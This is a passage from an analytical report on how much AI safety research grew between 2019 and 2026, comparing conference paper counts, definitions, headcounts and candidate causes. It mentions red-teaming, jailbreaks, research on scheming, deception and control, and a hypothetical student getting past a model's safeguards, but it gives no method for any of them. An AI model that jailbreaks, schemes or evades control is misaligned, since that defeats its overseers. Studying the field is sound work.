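| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 25-fold rise in the share since 2019 depends on that year's nine papers. Measured from 2020, the rise is about 12-fold.

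Between 2021 and 2023 the share of research about safety grew by roughly half each year. At that rate it would have reached about 2.3 per cent in 2024 and a little over 5 per cent in 2026. Instead it nearly tripled in 2024, then grew by 46 and 37 per cent in the next two years. Safety research was already growing, so the jump between 2023 and 2024 most needs explaining. The earlier growth rate is uncertain because it comes from only 180 papers.

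The largest topics are interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), which means attacking a model to find its faults. Far fewer papers cover the topics closest to Bostrom's worries. There are 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, and 9 on control, which tries to stop a model from doing damage even if it is working against its operators.

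The count leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts, so it is better evidence of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of how much safety research exists.

### How the definition changes the answer

A second count, *Whose Safety?*, shows a similar trend across 69,290 papers at ten conferences, including language and ethics conferences. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The largest jump also came between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent.

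The agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it looks because their data and methods overlap. About 59 per cent of the papers in *Whose Safety?* come from the same three conferences, and both counts used models from the DeepSeek family. They also define safety in nearly the same way, as research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. Their agreement shows that the classification is fairly repeatable, but not that this definition is the right one.

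The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a much broader definition of AI safety than the three-conference count. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, compared with 215 in the three-conference count up to the end of 2023. ETO's yearly total rose by 312 per cent over the period, but safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research. The share is small despite the broad definition because ETO compares safety with AI articles of every kind, not just those at the leading conferences.

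ETO staff labelled articles by hand using a written definition of safety research. ETO used these labels to develop and check simple automatic rules, then trained its classifier on articles the rules had labelled. ETO says that under the definition, an article was less likely to count as safety research if it relied on benchmark gains to show its value. The total therefore probably leaves out some of the papers that a benchmark would produce, which makes it a poor test of whether benchmarks attract safety researchers.

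Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the three-conference count. It uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety, at six conferences. The number of these papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but their share of papers at the general conferences stayed near 8 per cent.

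| Count | Research included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three-conference count | Risks from highly capable systems | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| *Whose Safety?* | Much the same, at ten conferences | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety or ethics, at twelve conferences | 6.3% over 2020–2025 |
| ETO | AI working as intended, with few side effects | About 2% over 2018–2023 |
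| Stanford HAI | Privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | About 8% throughout |

Depending on the definition, it is therefore accurate to say that safety research has grown very quickly, or that research on AI's harms takes up no more of the field than it did in 2019. The narrower definition is more useful for explaining why researchers took up alignment, because the broad ones include large literatures that never needed alignment's advocates to attract researchers. But even the narrow definition includes much more than alignment.

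### How many people work on it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers in 2025, with another 500 in policy and other non-technical work. The same person's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The method was to list organisations, look at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and make an informed guess for each.

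These numbers are rough and probably too low. Commenters were surprised by how few people the list included from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One pointed out that each update had also raised the figures for earlier years, perhaps because the list kept missing people already in the field, and suggested that the true figure for 2025 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

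Because the list is made up of organisations, it can also easily miss a professor who works on safety part-time. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the person who made the estimates suspected that safety work at universities had grown faster than the new organisations had.

The paper counts support this suspicion. The number of full-time technical researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose more than 15-fold. The existing specialists can't have written all of those papers unless they became far more productive or started sending much more of their work to conferences.

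### Who the newcomers were

The three-conference count also included a full-text search of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The search found such links in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 (16 per cent) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be obtained.

On these figures, papers without a link rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85 per cent of the growth. The team thought they had missed around 10 per cent of affiliations, but correcting for that lowers the share only to about 83 per cent.

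"Outside" here means only that a paper had no detectable link to a name on the list. Its authors may still have used a dataset from Anthropic or a sparse autoencoder from Google DeepMind, or taken a safety course as students. The safety organisations could have done a lot to make the work possible without appearing in the paper.

Many of the newcomers have not stayed long so far. Of the 20,690 people with papers in Roytburg and Miller's safety and ethics collection, 78 per cent had written only one. In a field growing this fast, many authors will have arrived too recently to publish a second paper, and some were probably students who helped with one project. But the figure is also consistent with researchers from other subfields trying a safety problem and then going back to their usual work.

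The growth was also international. ETO's tables for 2019–2024 show safety articles growing by 66 per cent in the United States, 365 per cent in China and 1,481 per cent in India, which started from a very low base. Eight of the ten largest producers were universities or public research institutes. In Stanford HAI's count, papers with Chinese authors rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while papers with American authors fell from 788 to 394. A swing that large in one year may partly reflect how HAI assigned papers to countries. Still, Duan seems to have been right to expect Chinese researchers to join in, though these figures don't show that benchmarks drew them in.

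*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built by starting from about 350 and looking for others that cited at least three of them. Its creator, a former quantitative trader new to the field, had the impression that most were not substantive and that their authors were mainly trying to get cited and build an academic career. Those motives are roughly what Duan and Hendrycks hoped for, since they wanted people to work on safety for ordinary professional reasons. The disagreement is over whether the resulting papers are useful.

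### How much is existing work under a new name

Some of the growth may come from researchers relabelling their existing work as safety. Hobbhahn had met academics who wanted to do this. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted in 2024 that people had also begun to use "AI safety" for problems such as bias, not only existential risk, a change that some in the field welcomed and others criticised. Parts of the field also predate the recent boom. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds growth since 2016 and much work on safe reinforcement learning.

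Whether a paper counts as safety research can also depend on the kind of model involved. *Whose Safety?* classes robustness research on ordinary vision models as reliability, but on large language models as safety. A researcher who switches from fooling image classifiers to fooling chatbots therefore adds to the safety total, even if the methods are much the same.

Stanford's keywords allow a rough check, because they don't depend on this distinction. They matched 276 papers on security and safety in 2023, 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025, or about 3.2, 4.4 and 4.0 per cent of the papers the six conferences accepted. The narrow count rose from 1.5 to 6.1 per cent over the same years. One would expect this pattern if a lot of older robustness and security work had moved into the narrow class.

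But the keyword search misses a lot. It found fewer security and safety papers at six conferences in 2025 than the language model found at three. It probably counted interpretability papers under transparency, and it may miss newer terms because researchers in this field coin them so quickly.

There is also some evidence against relabelling. *Whose Safety?* used a second step to remove papers that mentioned safety only as a side issue, which cut 3,172 candidates to 2,182. The trend looked the same after this step, and safety became more central to the papers as the field grew. However, this step was the least reliable part of the classification. A second model gave the same result for 85 per cent of papers, but most of that agreement could have arisen by chance because the large majority of papers passed. The models also classified papers from their abstracts alone, and the abstract is the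 first thing a researcher would change to make a paper sound like safety research.

Nobody has yet separated relabelled work from new work, which would require checking what each author worked on before. Some papers that look relabelled reflect a real change in research, since a robustness researcher who switches from images to chatbots is now working on a problem that alignment researchers care about.

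### Chat models that failed in public

ICLR takes submissions in the autumn before the conference, ICML in the winter and NeurIPS in May. The papers counted for 2024 were therefore submitted between about September 2023 and May 2024, and those for 2023 a year earlier. A cause of the 2024 jump should have appeared in time to influence the later group but too late to have much effect on the earlier one.

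The timing of ChatGPT's release fits well. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, after the deadline for ICLR 2023 and weeks before the one for ICML. By the autumn of 2023, researchers had had most of a year to study it and its rivals. Anyone could see a chatbot invent facts or give dangerous instructions after a clever prompt, the kind of example some of Gates's interviewees had asked for.

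If this was the main cause, topics about chatbot behaviour should have grown most. Alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards make up 40 per cent of the safety papers in the three-conference count. *Whose Safety?* also reports a shift from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. But these findings fit partly because of how safety is defined, which makes work on language models more likely to count.

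Public failures alone don't explain why safety research took off more than ethics research, since chatbots give biased answers as well as dangerous ones. In *Whose Safety?*, the share of papers on ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, and the share on safety overtook it in 2025. Perhaps jailbreaks attracted researchers because they were new, while bias in language models was already a familiar subject, or perhaps something specific to safety also drew researchers in.

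### Models that academics could open up

A university researcher could prompt ChatGPT but could not study its internals or retrain it. Doing either requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, which included versions trained to chat, and other capable open models appeared around the same time.

If this explanation is right, work that needs a model's parameters should have grown, as should work by people outside the big companies, and both have. The two largest topics, interpretability and alignment training, usually need access to the parameters and account for 48 per cent of the safety papers. In *Whose Safety?*, 38 per cent of safety papers analyse a model's internals, compared with 2 per cent of ethics papers. Open models could therefore also help explain why safety grew faster than ethics, where researchers had less use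 for the parameters.

Downloadable models would also help explain the growth in countries with few safety organisations, since a student in Beijing or Bangalore can download the same model as a student in Boston.

The dates fit less well. Llama 2 came out only about two months before the ICLR 2024 deadline, so it should have had more effect on the two later conferences that year. The data for all three conferences are public, so anyone could check this by comparing them. Interpretability researchers had also been using GPT-2, an open model released in 2019, for years, so only open models that could hold a conversation were new in 2023.

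### Grants and jobs

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, is the donor named most often in the acknowledgements of safety papers. It appears in 120 papers in the three-conference count, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. But even if none of the 120 would have existed without the grants, they make up only about 5 per cent of the roughly 2,300 papers the team could read.

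The share of papers linked to safety organisations and funders fell during the jump. If grants had driven the jump, that share should have risen or at least held steady. The big government programmes also came too late to explain it. The UK's Alignment Project began in 2025, so it could have affected at most some of the 2026 papers.

Money may have mattered more before the jump. Donors paid for training programmes, early research and prizes when few others would, and some of the students they supported now supervise students of their own. MATS, one of these programmes, led 48 papers in the count, more than any other organisation on the list. Papers' acknowledgements would not show most of this influence.

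Jobs at AI companies could have drawn people into safety research directly, by paying them to do it, or indirectly, by giving students a reason to learn it. The paper count shows little of the direct effect. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, together at most a tenth of the total, even if none of these papers were joint work. But companies publish less than they used to, so their share of the research is probably higher than their share of the papers.

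*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives companies a larger role. In its sample of leading institutions, from January 2020 to March 2025, companies produced 255 papers on safety and reliability, or 20 per cent of their papers on generative AI, while universities produced 438, or 14 per cent of theirs. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, as one would expect of firms that sell models.

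The effect on students is harder to see, because a doctoral student who studies red-teaming in the hope of joining Anthropic but never gets the job appears in the data only as a university author. One commenter on the headcount noted that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, so students certainly had more jobs to aim for. But Stanford HAI reports that new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and that the additional graduates went into academia. These figures cover all of AI, but they suggest that universities had room to take up new subjects without losing all their recruits to industry.

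### Warnings and incidents

In 2023 several of the field's most respected people began to warn publicly about AI. *Whose Safety?* recounts that Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone that year that he considered digital intelligence replacing humans at the top a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In November governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, where they commissioned a scientific assessment of the risks, led by Yoshua Bengio. The second edition came out in 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

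Fear of extinction or loss of control fits the timing about as well as chat models and open weights do, but it doesn't fit the topics. If that fear had drawn people into the field, we would expect many papers on deception, dangerous capabilities and control. In *Whose Safety?*, these topics and biological risk together account for 28 of 2,182 papers, or 1.3 per cent. The three-conference count, which runs to 2026, has 101 such papers, or 4.3 per cent. Some of this work appears in company reports instead of at conferences, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

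Warnings could also have helped indirectly. A reviewer who had read Hinton's interviews might be less inclined to treat a safety paper as eccentric, and a supervisor might be more willing to let a student try one. That would help every topic the community called safety, including interpretability, more than it would help ethics. This is a plausible explanation for why safety grew faster, but counting papers cannot test it because nobody knows what the same reviewers would have decided a few years earlier.

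*Whose Safety?* found that only 11 per cent of safety papers' abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, and 37 per cent describe no harm at all. Abstracts are short and technical, so this is weak evidence about motives. But it is what one would expect if many researchers found the technical problem interesting or publishable and weren't worried about harm themselves.

AI incidents fit the timing worst, because their sharp rise came after the jump in papers. Stanford HAI reports 362 documented incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The incidents of 2026 can hardly have affected the paper counts, because submissions to ICML 2026 closed around the end of January. If those incidents draw researchers in, the effect should begin to show at NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027, probably in work on AI agents and on keeping models under control. Both topics are small now, so a large rise would be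 easy to notice.

### What the counts cannot separate

ChatGPT, the first widely used open chat models, the public warnings and the Bletchley summit all came within a year of each other, so yearly counts can't show how much each contributed. The counts are more useful for ruling out causes. Incidents and the government grants of 2025 came too late, and philanthropic grants directly account for too few papers.

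It is similarly hard to tell whether measurable progress drew researchers to safety. About 94 per cent of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* use automated metrics, compared with 69 per cent of the ethics papers, and safety is the field that grew. We would expect this if researchers prefer problems with a score. But mainstream conferences publish 97 per cent of those safety papers and only 66 per cent of the ethics papers, and nearly everyone who publishes there uses automated metrics, so the difference may come from where the papers are published rather than from the problems they study.

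Researchers could add details that the counts leave out, mostly from data that already exist. They could date each paper to the month by its first appearance as a preprint, instead of only to the year, record which model it studied, and look up what its authors had worked on before. They could also ask the authors why they changed topic, though people tend to remember their motives as simpler than they were.

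Even then, it may be impossible to separate some of the causes. Suppose a student in 2023 reads about chatbots giving dangerous advice, downloads an open model, writes a program that gets past its safeguards and reports how often it succeeds. The student might have written about something else if the public failure, the open model or the success rate had been missing.
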